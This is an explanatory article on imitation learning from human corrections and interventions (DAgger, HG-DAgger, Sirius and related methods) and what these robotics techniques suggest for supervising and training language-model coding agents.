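# What the oversight of language model agents can learn from robots that learn from human corrections

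## What counts as a human correction, for a robot and for a language agent?

Learning from human corrections is a branch of robotics and machine learning in which a machine learns from a person's objections to what it is doing. The person might press a stop button, take the controls, push a robot's arm aside or explain what to do instead. Roboticists have studied such corrections for more than fifteen years, mostly with arms that handle objects on a table. More recently, people have begun to supervise language agents in much the same way. A language agent is a language model that acts over many steps using tools such as a command line, a code editor or a web browser. Developers interrupt these agents, refuse their requests for permission and rewrite their work.

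An intervention is any act by which a human supervisor stops, overrides or takes over from a running machine. A correction is an intervention that also shows or states what the machine should have done. Usage varies, and the survey *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) uses "correction" mainly for hands-on changes to a robot's motion, from which the robot learns its goal. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) divides a correction into four parts: the robot's path up to the intervention, the moment the person steps in, the rest of the path the robot had planned, and the path the person replaced it with. The safest inference is only that the person preferred the new path to the planned one, since the new path may be a hurried rescue and far from ideal.

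### A mug and a database

A robot arm is carrying a mug of coffee across a desk, and its shortest path passes over an open laptop. The arm would probably not spill the coffee, but the person at the desk does not want to risk it and pushes the arm to one side. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) ran a version of this task with a real seven-jointed arm.

A developer might ask a coding agent to remove duplicate customer records from a company's database. The agent reads the database's structure, writes a script that deletes any record sharing an email address with another, and is about to run it on the live database without a backup. Here too the agent would get the job done, but the developer objects to its method, because two relatives may share an email address and nobody can restore a deleted record without a backup. Such objections are ordinary,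 and *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found in a survey of 203 developers that people step in when an agent has misunderstood the task, picked an unsuitable approach or changed more than they asked for.

The state is the current situation, which for the arm means the positions and speeds of its joints and the locations of the mug and the laptop. An action is what the arm does next, here a set of torques (twisting forces) at the joints. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks the next action from what the machine has observed. A trajectory is one run from start to finish, including all its observations and actions. A demonstration is a recording of the person doing the task, for instance by steering the arm around the laptop by remote control.

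Imitation learning trains a policy on demonstrations. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, trains the policy to copy the recorded actions. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives the quantity to minimise as −Σ log π(aₜ | o≤ₜ, l), summed over the steps of a demonstration. Here π is the probability that the policy gives to the demonstrator's action aₜ, given everything observed up to step t (o≤ₜ) and the instruction in words (l). The sum shrinks as the policy gives the demonstrator's actions higher probability.

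Reinforcement learning doesn't require demonstrations. It uses a reward, a number that scores what happens, and adjusts the policy by trial and error to make the total reward over a trajectory as large as possible. Losey and colleagues write the reward for the mug as r = θ·φ − λ‖u‖². The list φ holds measurable features of the motion, such as the mug's distance from the laptop, and θ holds the weight the person puts on each. The last term is a penalty for the force u that the person applies, so a run that needs no pushing scores higher. Only the person knows θ, so a push can give the robot information about it.

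For the database, an engineer might set the reward at 1 when the company's tests pass and 0 when they fail. The reward could be the same with or without a backup, but the agent can learn from a human correction that the backup matters.

### From motor commands to tool calls

*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) formally describes a coding agent using the same scheme. An action is a tool call, such as a command to the database. The state is the agent's whole interaction history, meaning the original request and every tool call and output since. Time advances in turns, and each turn adds one tool call and its output to the end of the state. The state therefore keeps growing, unlike the arm's, which is a short list of numbers overwritten at each instant.

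But the document can differ from the database. If a colleague adds a thousand customers while the agent is working, nothing in the history shows the change. *SIRI* (2026) therefore treats the history as an incomplete summary of a hidden true state, and *ProgAgent* (2026) divides the state into an environment (databases, files, tools) and the interaction history. Robots have the same problem, since a camera cannot see behind the laptop. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, treat a single observation as the full state, and admit in a footnote that this is not true in general.

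The two machines differ most in memory. Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models, which build on a language model and turn camera images and an instruction into motor commands. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), most of them act only on the current moment, partly because long histories take a lot of computation to process. After a person pushes the robot's arm and lets go, such a policy has no record of the push except the arm's new position. A coding agent keeps a developer's message in its state for as long as the session's history lasts, although nothing in the scheme guarantees that the policy will give the message much weight.

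The clocks differ too. A large vision-language-action model computes a few times a second, while the arm needs commands tens of times a second, so the model puts out a batch of future actions at once. A turn has no fixed length, and the agent can usually leave the database alone while it computes. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 real coding sessions. With Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median response to a user's message took about 20 seconds, and one in a thousand took 55 minutes or longer. (Each response can contain many tool calls, so it spans many turns in the formal sense.)

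### Six signals, from a stop to a finished edit

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a common way to read very different human signals. They model each signal as a choice from a set of options and match every option to a trajectory. The probability that the person picks an option is proportional to exp(β·r), where r is the reward of the matching trajectory and β measures how reliably the person picks the best one. A learner can then work backwards from the choice to the reward. With a stop button there are just two options, pressing it and doing nothing. Pressing it means that freezing on the spot beats carrying on, and gives no hint of where the mug should go instead. A richer set of options allows a more informative choice, which gives a rough order:

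| Signal | Arm with the mug | Agent with the database | What stays unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Emergency button | Interrupt; rejected plan or command | What to do instead |
| Good/bad rating | "Bad" after the run | Thumbs down | Which part was bad |
| Takeover | Steering by remote control | Manual edit of the script mid-session | The reason |
| Physical push | Pressing the moving arm aside | Amending the plan (a loose match) | Which effects of the push were intended |
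| Spoken instruction | "Keep away from the laptop" | Follow-up message | How to carry it out |
| Edit of the finished result | Reshaping the recorded path | Rewriting or deleting code before saving it | What went wrong along the way |

The order is not strict, and a clumsy takeover may convey less than one well-chosen sentence.

Engineers have traditionally treated emergency stops as failures that should be rare. Bıyık's *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* describes work that learns from these stops, though often crudely, by giving every intervention the same penalty. When a supervisor rejects a language agent's plan, that is also a stop, but it comes before the agent has done anything, such as run a script that deletes files. Coding agents give supervisors many chances to stop them this way through approval prompts, each covering a single proposed action.

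Welte and Rayyes (2025), in *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation*, mainly distinguish evaluative feedback, on how well the machine did, from corrective feedback, on how to do better. Someone who can't steer a robot arm can still rate its performance, but the learner must then find better behaviour largely by trial and error. Ratings also depend on what the person expects. Jeon and colleagues cite studies in which people rewarded and punished a robot according to what they had expected of it, so a person may give a usually excellent agent a thumbs down for work that would have pleased them a month earlier. A simple "bad" is still useful alongside corrections. The method in *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (2021), as Welte and Rayyes describe it, lets the person exclude from the training data any stretches of a run that no correction could have saved.

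A takeover supplies replacement actions, which *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) calls an absolute correction. A relative correction gives only a direction, such as "further left", without the distance, and takes less mental effort from the teacher than a demonstration. A push shares features with both. It moves the arm by a definite amount, but Losey and colleagues use it as evidence about the weights θ, so a push away from one part of the laptop also changes the planned path past the rest.

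Words can convey things that a physical push can't, including timing and reasons. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) gives the example "Lower the gripper further down before closing it". Words can also save time. Bıyık reports that learning from spoken or written comments took almost half the time of learning from choices between two runs, because the person had to watch only one. But the agent has to interpret the words sensibly. An agent that does nothing at all has complied with "don't touch the live database", but Jeon and colleagues point out that a person who wanted nothing done would have asked for that. A few corrections can help a lot when a person combines words with a takeover. In *OopsieRecover* (2026), a person took over from a vision-language-action model and also described the intended behaviour. With five to eight corrections per task, average progress on real-world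 tasks reached 61.0%, against 35.1% for the next-best method.

Editing the finished result is the most explicit correction, because the person supplies the full answer. But it comes last and covers only what the result contains. Wu and colleagues point out that an agent can delete data by running a command, or expose a secret by reading a file, without leaving a trace in the finished code. Editing the agent's script afterwards also doesn't restore customer records that the script has already deleted.

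People mostly correct coding agents with words. In Baumann and colleagues' data, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of exchanges, and in 45.7% they sent a later message correcting the work, rejecting it or reporting a failure. In sessions where agents wrote at least some of the saved code, 59.4% of the agents' output survived and users deleted 29.8%. The breakdown implies that users rewrote roughly 3% by hand. In a separate quarter of the sessions, people wrote all the saved code themselves, so manual work is more common than the 3% suggests. These shares are best treated as approximate, because the developers had volunteered to log their sessions in public and a language model sorted their messages.

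### From human reward to corrected robot models

The early methods learned from evaluations. In TAMER (2008), Knox and Stone had a person score a learner's behaviour as it acted; the learner built a model of those scores and chose the actions that the model rated highest. MacGlashan and colleagues' COACH (2017) accounted for people judging a learner against its current standard, praising improvement and giving no more feedback once the behaviour is good enough. (An unrelated 2015 method, which learns from corrective advice, has the same name.) DAgger (2011) had an expert label the situations that the learner itself had reached, but the expert was usually another program because the labelling was too much work for a person. HG-DAgger (2019) made this practical by letting the person choose when to take over. Intervention Weighted Regression (2020) also trained on the periods when the robot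 was in control, drawing equally on these and the interventions. Google's RT-2 introduced the term "vision-language-action model" in 2023, and by early 2025 Hi Robot accepted spoken corrections while it worked. Later that year, Amin and colleagues trained a vision-language-action model on demonstrations, its own attempts and expert takeovers. On some of the hardest tasks, which included making espresso and folding laundry, this more than doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved the failures. By September 2026, researchers had become more interested in what a correction is evidence for. BEE (2026) predicts how a person would correct each proposed action, rather than copying the corrections, and constrains the robot most in the directions where people's corrections agree.

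### Repairing the run and changing the policy

A correction can repair the current run, and it can also change the policy so that later runs go differently. When the repair works, people can easily assume, wrongly, that the policy has changed too.

Losey and colleagues' main experiment concerns repair. Ten people with technical backgrounds corrected two versions of the arm. The standard version yielded while they pushed, then returned to its planned path. The other updated its estimate of θ from the push and re-planned the rest of the motion. People pushed the re-planning arm with less force and for less time, and they rated its understanding of their wishes at 5.1 on a seven-point scale, against 1.7 for the standard arm. They did not find it easier to predict. The robot began every task with the wrong objective, so the experiment shows learning within a run but not whether the robot would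 have retained what it learned until the next day.

Jeon and colleagues argue that if someone hits the off switch in a panic, the robot should also avoid the same disaster in future. This requires a lasting change to the estimated reward or to the policy itself, as when Amin and colleagues retrained their model on the takeovers they had collected.

The two uses are especially easy to confuse with a coding agent. Suppose the developer writes "never run deletions on the live database". The message joins the history, which is the agent's state, and the agent may well follow it for the rest of the session. This looks like learning, but the policy has not changed. A new session starts with a new history, so the rule is lost unless someone has saved it in a file that the agent reads at the start, or the agent's maker has trained the model on the exchange.

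Training on the exchange is complicated because a correction responds to what a particular agent did. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) faced this problem in *SWE-WhatIf* when they tried to reuse recorded coding sessions to test new agents. One recorded user had scolded the agent for saving a code change too early, a complaint that doesn't apply to an agent that has waited. Kim and colleagues had to reconstruct what each user wanted, and under what conditions the user would object, before they could apply the old corrections to an agent that behaved differently.

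## Why does a learner need corrections of its own mistakes?

Corrections are worth collecting because they are tied to one agent's behaviour, though this also makes them hard to reuse. A learner's mistakes lead it into situations that no demonstration covers, so someone has to show it how to recover.

Suppose a skilled person steers the robot arm around the laptop twenty times, keeping the mug well clear of the keyboard each time. An engineer then trains a policy to copy the recordings. The trained arm copies them closely but drifts two centimetres too far left early in its run. No recording shows what to do from there, so its next movement may be wrong and take it even further from anything in the recordings. Covariate shift is this gap between the situations in the training data and those that the learner's own actions lead it into.

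A coding agent can drift in the same way. An experienced engineer looks up the name of the customer table before querying it. An agent trained on the engineer's demonstrations may get an error message if it guesses the name instead. If the engineer never made that mistake, the demonstrations don't show how to recover from it.

### DAgger, step by step

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, as a remedy. (They presented it at a conference in 2011, the date people usually give for it.) It works in rounds:

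1. The expert does the task, and the learner trains on the recordings, as in behaviour cloning.
2. The learner tries the task. At each step the system carries out the expert's choice of action with probability β and the learner's with probability 1 − β. β usually starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0 over the rounds.
3. For every situation along the way, the expert supplies the action that it would have taken there, even where the learner was in control.
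4. The engineer adds these labelled situations to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the engineer keeps whichever policy does best in validation.

Training on all the data collected so far, not just the newest batch, helps keep the policy from repeating earlier mistakes as it learns to correct others.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, with a human expert. The policy received a shrunken image of the track and set the steering five times a second. The track floated in space, so a badly steered kart fell off. With behaviour cloning, extra laps of expert driving did not reduce the falls, because the laps were nearly alike and taught the learner little about recovering. DAgger added one lap of about 1,000 images per round. The kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen.

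They also tested it on Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. The cloned player often got stuck against an obstacle because the expert always jumped from a distance, so its recordings never showed how to get over an obstacle from right beside it. DAgger's player got stuck too, but then received labels for that situation. Letting the expert play some of the early steps helped slightly, possibly because the early data otherwise contained many near-identical examples of the player stuck.

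The human expert had to give the correct steering for every image while the learner drove the kart. HG-DAgger later reduced this kind of labour by letting the expert take over.

### What a one per cent error rate can cost

Ross and colleagues put an upper limit on the harm from covariate shift. Suppose a task lasts T steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1, and ε is the chance that the learner's action differs from the expert's in a situation that the expert visits. A cloned policy's total loss can then exceed the expert's by up to T²ε. The learner has at most a Tε chance of making a mistake during the task, and after a mistake it may never recover, which adds a loss of up to T. With an error rate of 0.01 over 50 steps, the extra loss is up to 0.01 × 50² = 25, equivalent to failing half the steps. This limit is a little too high because a mistake at step 30 can affect only the 20 steps that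 remain, and a tighter count gives about 12.

Large losses do occur in constructed examples. Ross and colleagues cite a task of predicting a sequence one item at a time, where each prediction depends on the one before. At the same 1% error rate and length of 50 predictions, their formula gives an average of about 9 mistakes, compared with half a mistake if the predictions were independent.

For DAgger, the extra cost is at most uTε plus a constant that does not grow with T. The factor u measures how hard it is to recover from errors. It is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. In the example, Tε is 0.5. If the expert can undo any mistake in one step, u is 1 and uTε is half a step, compared with 25 steps for cloning.

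A drifting mug is easy to bring back, so u is small. But if a coding agent deletes customer records that have no backup, no expert can recover them, so u can be as large as T and the bound returns to 25 steps. DAgger's guarantee is therefore of little use for irreversible mistakes, which a supervisor has to prevent.

The comparison also somewhat overstates DAgger's advantage, because ε is defined differently in the two bounds. For DAgger, it is the error rate over all the situations that successive versions of the learner reached. These are more varied than the situations the expert reached, so an error rate of 1% may be harder to achieve. The guarantee also requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, although the kart needed far fewer.

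### Motor commands and tokens

These bounds count each action as either right or wrong. This suits text, because a language model can reproduce the expert's next token (a word or piece of a word) exactly. A robot's torque is continuous, so the torque its policy chooses nearly always differs slightly from the expert's.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that these near misses can do far more damage than the T² bound suggests. With continuous actions, the learner's error when it acts can exceed its error on the training data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task, whereas with discrete actions, such as tokens, the factor is at most polynomial, for example T or T². If an error of a tenth of a millimetre grew by 20% a step, a rate invented for illustration, it would reach about 90 centimetres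 after 50 steps.

The theorem applies even when the effect of a nudge to the robot dies away quickly, both when the robot is left alone and when the expert controls it. The expert is deterministic and smooth, meaning that it takes similar actions in similar situations. The learner does not know how the robot responds to commands, and after the demonstrations it can neither practise nor ask the expert anything. Its policy must also be smooth, and must either be deterministic or add the same kind of random noise in every situation.

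In the proof, the learner has one of two possible robots, each with its own expert, and too few demonstrations to tell which one. Each expert's policy keeps its own robot steady but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe for either robot, but it would not imitate the expert. Any policy the learner chooses either copies the expert badly or destabilises one of the robots, which makes small errors grow exponentially.

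Robot engineers have ways around this. Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a hard case and found that diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually refining random noise, did better than plain cloning. Carrying out actions in batches of four or eight helped further, because the robot doesn't react to its own small deviations for a few steps and they have time to die away. Varied demonstrations also help, and with enough variety even plain cloning avoids the exponential growth in errors. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection…*, a 2025 follow-up, reports exponential improvements from both batching and varied demonstrations. But Simchowitz and colleagues also show that if the robot is unstable to begin with, no method that uses only expert demonstrations can avoid the problem in general.

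### Could a language agent learn from demonstrations alone?

Even polynomial growth can become large over a long task. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) argue in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that cloning may avoid this growth for text. They analyse cloning with the logarithmic loss, the sum of −log π that developers commonly minimise when training language models. If the expert is deterministic, the learner's shortfall is at most 8R·log(2|Π|/δ)/n, where R is the largest possible total reward, n is the number of demonstrations, |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses among, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails.

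This formula does not include the length of the task. If a coding agent receives a reward of 1 for passing the tests and 0 otherwise, R is 1, and a task of 500 steps needs no more demonstrations than a task of 50. If the agent can receive reward at every step, R equals the number of steps, and the shortfall grows in proportion to that number, as with DAgger.

Until the learner and expert first disagree, they follow exactly the same path, so the chance that they disagree somewhere in a run is the same whichever of them is in control. The learner can therefore reduce that chance by studying the expert's runs, without seeing its own mistakes. With the logarithmic loss, the bound on this chance shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows, at a rate that does not depend on their length. A run with a disagreement loses at most R, so errors do not compound.

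Foster and colleagues tested this on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, where longer tasks did not make cloning worse. Results for text generation were similar but less clear-cut. Foster and colleagues also proved that, under their conditions, no interactive method can do better than cloning in general. When the expert's choices are partly random, as a language model's usually are, the shortfall shrinks more slowly with n, but for pass/fail rewards it still does not depend on the length of the task.

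The conditions include using the same parameters at every step, which language models do. The more demanding condition is that the learner must be able to represent the expert's policy exactly. A small model trained on a much larger model's work probably cannot. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that when the learner cannot represent the expert's policy, the quality of its output falls with length, even with the logarithmic loss. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found a similar pattern in simulated control tasks. Cloning's losses grew strongly with length and DAgger's grew less. The results suggest that this happened mainly because the learner could not match the expert, and less because it had too little data. Noisy expert feedback may be another reason for a learner to train on its own runs, as *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026)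 argues.

Robots may need corrections because their motor commands are never exact, while language agents may need them because they can't fully copy their teacher. If so, language agents should benefit less from corrections as their ability approaches the teacher's.

### Handing over in the middle of a coding task

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues measured covariate shift in coding agents in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections* (2025). They had an expert model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and two student models already trained on its runs each attempt ten programming problems 50 times. After every turn, a separate model converted the run's history into a list of numbers, which the researchers used to calculate how far the students' histories were from the expert's. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept climbing.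 Random subsets of the expert's own runs stayed close together throughout. The distances don't measure how much of the difference between students and expert is harmful, and some of it may only be style.

To solve this problem, Lauffer and colleagues start a run with the student and switch to the expert at a random turn, up to about the thirtieth. The expert sees the history, isn't told that another model wrote it, and completes the task. In one run, the student failed to find a bug in 29 turns. The expert then found it, wrote a fix and tested it. They kept only the runs whose final code passed all the tests, and trained the student only on the expert's part of each.

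They evaluated the students on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with tests. In relative terms, the method solved 14% more problems than ordinary cloning with a student of 7 billion parameters and 13% more with one of 32 billion. The larger student solved 39.0% of the problems after training on 1,922 runs, half of them switched and half ordinary expert runs. It solved 34.4% after training on 2,000 ordinary expert runs and 36.0% after 3,000.

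The expert's actions matter as much as the situations the student gets into. When Lauffer and colleagues also trained the larger student on its own part of each run, it scored 31.8% instead of 40.0%, barely above its starting score of 31.2%. All of these runs had succeeded, but they still contained the student's bad habits. Switching later appeared to help slightly more than switching early (32.6% against 31%), though the difference is only about eight problems.

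### Mixing teacher and student turn by turn

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, stayed closer to the original DAgger algorithm. At each turn, either the student or the teacher acts, chosen at random, and the teacher acts less often as training goes on. The teacher also supplies its preferred action at every turn, and the student trains on these actions. They compared this with a scheme modelled on AggreVaTe, a relative of DAgger that Ross and Bagnell (2014) proposed in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*. In this scheme, the student acts up to some point and the teacher completes the run.

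Another rival was on-policy distillation, which Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, define as training a student on its own runs with guidance from a teacher. In the version that Li and colleagues tested, the student controls the whole run. The teacher then provides the probability it would have given to each token the student wrote, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses the theory behind DAgger to analyse such methods. Unlike DAgger, which needs only the teacher's actions, this kind of distillation needs the teacher's probabilities, which the providers of many commercial models do not release.

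The students were two small models from the Qwen3 family, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter coding model. These are the shares of problems solved on SWE-bench Verified, without 34 problems that the team could not run:

| Training method | Who acts during data collection | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 11.2% | 7.7% |
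| Reinforcement learning | Student | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Behaviour cloning | Teacher | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | Student | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| AggreVaTe-style | Student, then teacher | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger-style | Either, chosen at each turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

DAgger-style training beat on-policy distillation by 3.9 points for the smaller student and 3.6 for the larger. With 466 problems, each score has a statistical uncertainty of about two points, so neither gap would be convincing alone. But DAgger-style training scored higher for both students, and did so again on a separate set of 100 problems. The low scores for reinforcement learning are weaker evidence, because it used only 293 training problems, while the other methods used more than 2,300.

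DAgger-style training had its largest advantage over distillation early on. After about 3,000 training samples, the 4B student solved 20% of a 100-problem subset, compared with 13% under distillation. A weak student in full control tends to reach situations it can't recover from, where the teacher's guidance is of little use. The teacher's turns keep some runs on track, as the expert's turns did for Mario.

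Li and colleagues also measured the gap between the student's and teacher's next-token probabilities in situations the student had reached itself. With cloning, the gap fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. With DAgger-style training, it stayed near 0.10, as the theory of covariate shift would predict. Both methods taught the smaller student to submit an answer nearly every time, up from about half the time, so DAgger's extra successes came from better code.

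All these scores are far below those of the strongest models of late 2026. They are useful for comparing training methods on small models, but they don't indicate what coding agents can now do.

### How long the teacher has to stay

A teacher that completes every run may do more work than necessary. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) varied how many turns the teacher took after a random switch, in three kinds of task: answering questions by searching Wikipedia, doing chores in a text-based household, and working at a command line. The table shows the shortest takeover in each that worked nearly as well as having the teacher finish the run.

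| Task | Longest possible run | Teacher turns | Accuracy against full completion | Saving in teacher cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia questions | 5 turns | 2 | −0.07 points | 14% |
| Command line | 32 turns | 3 | −0.59 points | 22% |
| Household chores | 50 turns | 5 | −1.77 points | 22% |

Two turns out of five is not such a small share, so the command-line and household results are more informative, though also less certain. The command-line test had only 70 problems, and the true difference could plausibly be six points in either direction.

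The savings over cloning were larger. Two-turn takeovers beat the best result from full demonstrations on the Wikipedia questions and cost 20% less. Three-turn takeovers did the same on the command-line tasks and cost 83% less.

A single turn from the teacher was often too short to show how to recover from a mistake. Using three turns instead of one scored 7.8 points higher on command-line tasks and cost only 11% more. Most of the cost comes from reading everything the student has done so far, which the teacher must do before its first turn and can reuse for later ones.

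Calling the teacher only for runs that the student had failed cut teacher costs by 30% for the questions and 42% for the chores. When the researchers also dropped the teacher's late turns, accuracy stayed within 0.14 points of the full method's. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* suggests that these late turns often come from runs where the teacher itself was struggling, which would make them poor examples to copy.

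### Mistakes that show only later

In *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) doubt that DAgger's step-by-step labels suit language agents at all. They argue that an expert can judge a robot's action immediately, while many of an agent's actions can be judged only later, when a tool returns a result or the task fails. A teacher who labels each turn as it comes may therefore approve a mistake. DAgger also treats every label as correct, although teacher models make errors too.

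The SCoRe method lets the student complete its attempt first. If the answer is wrong, the teacher reads the whole run, finds the earliest error and replaces that one step. The student then continues from there by itself. The teacher can intervene up to five times, though most runs that needed help needed only one correction. A corrected run enters the training data only if the student eventually succeeds, which filters out many bad corrections.

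A 7-billion-parameter student that trained on these runs averaged 46.1 on eight mathematics and question-answering benchmarks, compared with 43.0 for cloning on the same number of tasks. SCoRe then adds reinforcement learning that starts just before the corrected error, so the student practises where it went wrong. This raised the student's average to 52.3, slightly above the 51.1 of its 72-billion-parameter teacher.

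Lyu and colleagues also derive a bound that grows linearly with task length, rather than quadratically. The bound assumes that the student already has a low error rate in the situations it reaches itself, which is what the training is meant to achieve. They present it as a comparison under standard assumptions, not a guarantee.

Unlike Lauffer and colleagues, they trained the student on its own steps as well as the teacher's, and the student improved. This may be because the teacher had checked the student's steps for errors, whereas Lauffer and colleagues' students were often struggling before the switch.

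Another answer to the objection is to have the expert complete the run. In the original DAgger, the expert only names the next action, so there is no final result to test. If the expert finishes the run, the engineer can test the result and discard runs that fail. But a run that passes can still contain steps that are bad examples. Lauffer and colleagues found successful runs in which the agent had repeated the same action or read files over and over. When they left these runs in the training data, the larger student's score fell from 40.0% to 36.4%.

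The evidence so far suggests that the objection is valid in principle but matters less than it appears to. In Li and colleagues' comparison, mixing teacher and learner turn by turn did better than letting the teacher complete the run. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* found no clear gain in accuracy from discarding the teacher's failed runs. For many coding mistakes, a strong teacher can apparently name a good next step without knowing how the run will end.

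However, tests can't catch every mistake. Suppose the agent merges the records of two relatives who share an email address, and the expert's script would have done the same. The tests pass, the run enters the training data, and nobody notices the mistake until one of the relatives complains.

### The expert was a stronger model

In all these experiments on language agents, the "expert" was a stronger model, not a person. Lauffer and colleagues mention human experts only as a possible extension. The racing game had a human expert, but its policy needed only one number at a time, the angle of a joystick.

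A teacher model can write down the action it would take at every turn of thousands of runs, in the format the student has to learn. Few people would do this even for one long run. It is more realistic for a person to take over partway through, but a developer who takes over at turn 20 must first work out what happened in the previous 19. The teacher models had to do the same work when they read the student's history. If the comparison holds, a developer who has done that work should stay in control for a few turns instead of correcting just one, though nobody has tested this with people.

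The teachers were also more capable than their students in every case, an advantage that a human supervisor of a strong coding agent may not have.

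## What can be read from the moment a person steps in, and from silence?

A person who takes over from a robot supplies corrective actions, and the timing of the takeover is a clue to what went wrong. Long stretches without a takeover may be informative too, since someone who leaves a robot alone may be content with what it is doing.

### Taking over at will

In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) let the person decide when to take control, which is why they called the method "human-gated". They objected that DAgger disrupts the feedback a human expert needs to drive well. If the learner steers while the expert only supplies labels, the expert never feels the effect of their own steering. If control switches at random, the wheel seems to respond late and the expert may overcorrect.

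In HG-DAgger, the learner drives until the person judges the situation unsafe. The person then steers back to safety and returns control. As in DAgger, the training data grow each round, but only with steps the person drove.

Each learner had to weave between parked cars, spaced about 30 metres apart, on a two-lane road. Every method started from a policy cloned from 10,000 expert labels and received roughly 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger's learner improved faster and more steadily than the others, measured by how often it left the road or hit a car. DAgger's learner became erratic in the later rounds, when it had control more of the time. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the perceived lag made the expert's labels worse. They also trained policies on a real car, with simulated obstacles, where the driver took over by turning the wheel. They warn that the method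 doesn't suit tasks where a person can't spot danger and react quickly.

HG-DAgger uses the moment of takeover only to set a threshold for the learner's doubt. The learner consists of several neural networks, and the system measures doubt by how much their outputs disagree. It records the doubt at each takeover and sets the threshold to the average of the last quarter of these values, from when the learner was nearly fully trained. Doubt above the threshold suggests that the finished policy is in a situation it can't handle. The policy does not learn from the steps the robot took alone.

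### Before and after a takeover

Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, make use of those steps as well. Their system, Sirius, gives each recorded step a weight, which multiplies that step's term in the behaviour-cloning loss. The weight is the share that a kind of step should have in training divided by its actual share of the data. The actual shares in this example are invented:

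| Kind of step | Share of the data | Share in training | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Takeover | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Robot, just before a takeover | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| Robot, at other times | 65% | 30% | 0.46 |

Takeovers always get half the total training weight because they are scarce and come from situations the robot can't manage. The steps just before a takeover get no weight because people react late. Liu and colleagues' operator took about two seconds to react, long enough for the robot to carry out 15 actions. The robot was probably already making its mistake during those actions, so copying them would teach the mistake. The robot's other steps count as mildly approved.

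Performance fell when Liu and colleagues removed the special treatment of any one kind of step, and it peaked when takeovers made up half the total. Over three rounds, Sirius beat the best earlier methods by 8% in simulation and 27% on real robots. Takeovers also helped the researchers decide what to store. When they kept only 500 runs, discarding those with the fewest interventions first, the policy did at least as well as with all the data and trained twice as fast. However, each task had only one operator, and another person might react faster or tolerate more before stepping in.

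A weight of zero stops the robot from copying the mistake, but doesn't teach it what to do instead. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) gives the example of a robot that veers off its path. If the supervisor takes over just before it hits a tree, the robot learns to avoid trees but may not learn to stay on the path. The supervisor may be late because they were distracted or were waiting to see whether the robot would recover.

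To fix this, Zhu and colleagues ask supervisors afterwards roughly how much error they had let build up, assuming that people know this in hindsight. The learner can then compare stretches of different runs. A stretch that made a lax supervisor step in must be worse than one that an equally or more attentive supervisor let pass. The learner uses many such comparisons to estimate how bad every action is, including actions for which it has no correction. In simulated driving and on a simulated humanoid robot, this reduced crashes without harming performance. The method also sensibly gives more weight to silence when the supervisor is attentive.

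A takeover also prevents something, and Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, train on the situations that it prevented. Suppose a simulated car is about to drive straight into a parked van, and the person steers left:

1. Before the car acts, the system predicts where it would be over the next ten steps (one second) if it kept repeating its proposed action. It draws this path on the screen, so the person can step in early.
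2. When the person steers left, the system records that "left" is better than "straight on" in the current position.
3. It assumes that the same holds at each of the next L predicted positions, and records the same preference there.
4. Training makes the preferred action more likely relative to the rejected one, by minimising −log σ(β[log π(a⁺|s) − log π(a⁻|s)]). Here a⁺ is the person's action, a⁻ is the car's, s is the actual or predicted situation, β sets the strength of the preference, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The policy also clones the person's actual driving.

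The labels in step 3 are guesses about situations that never occurred. A larger L covers more of the danger ahead, but steering left may no longer be right after a few steps. In the driving task, four steps worked best.

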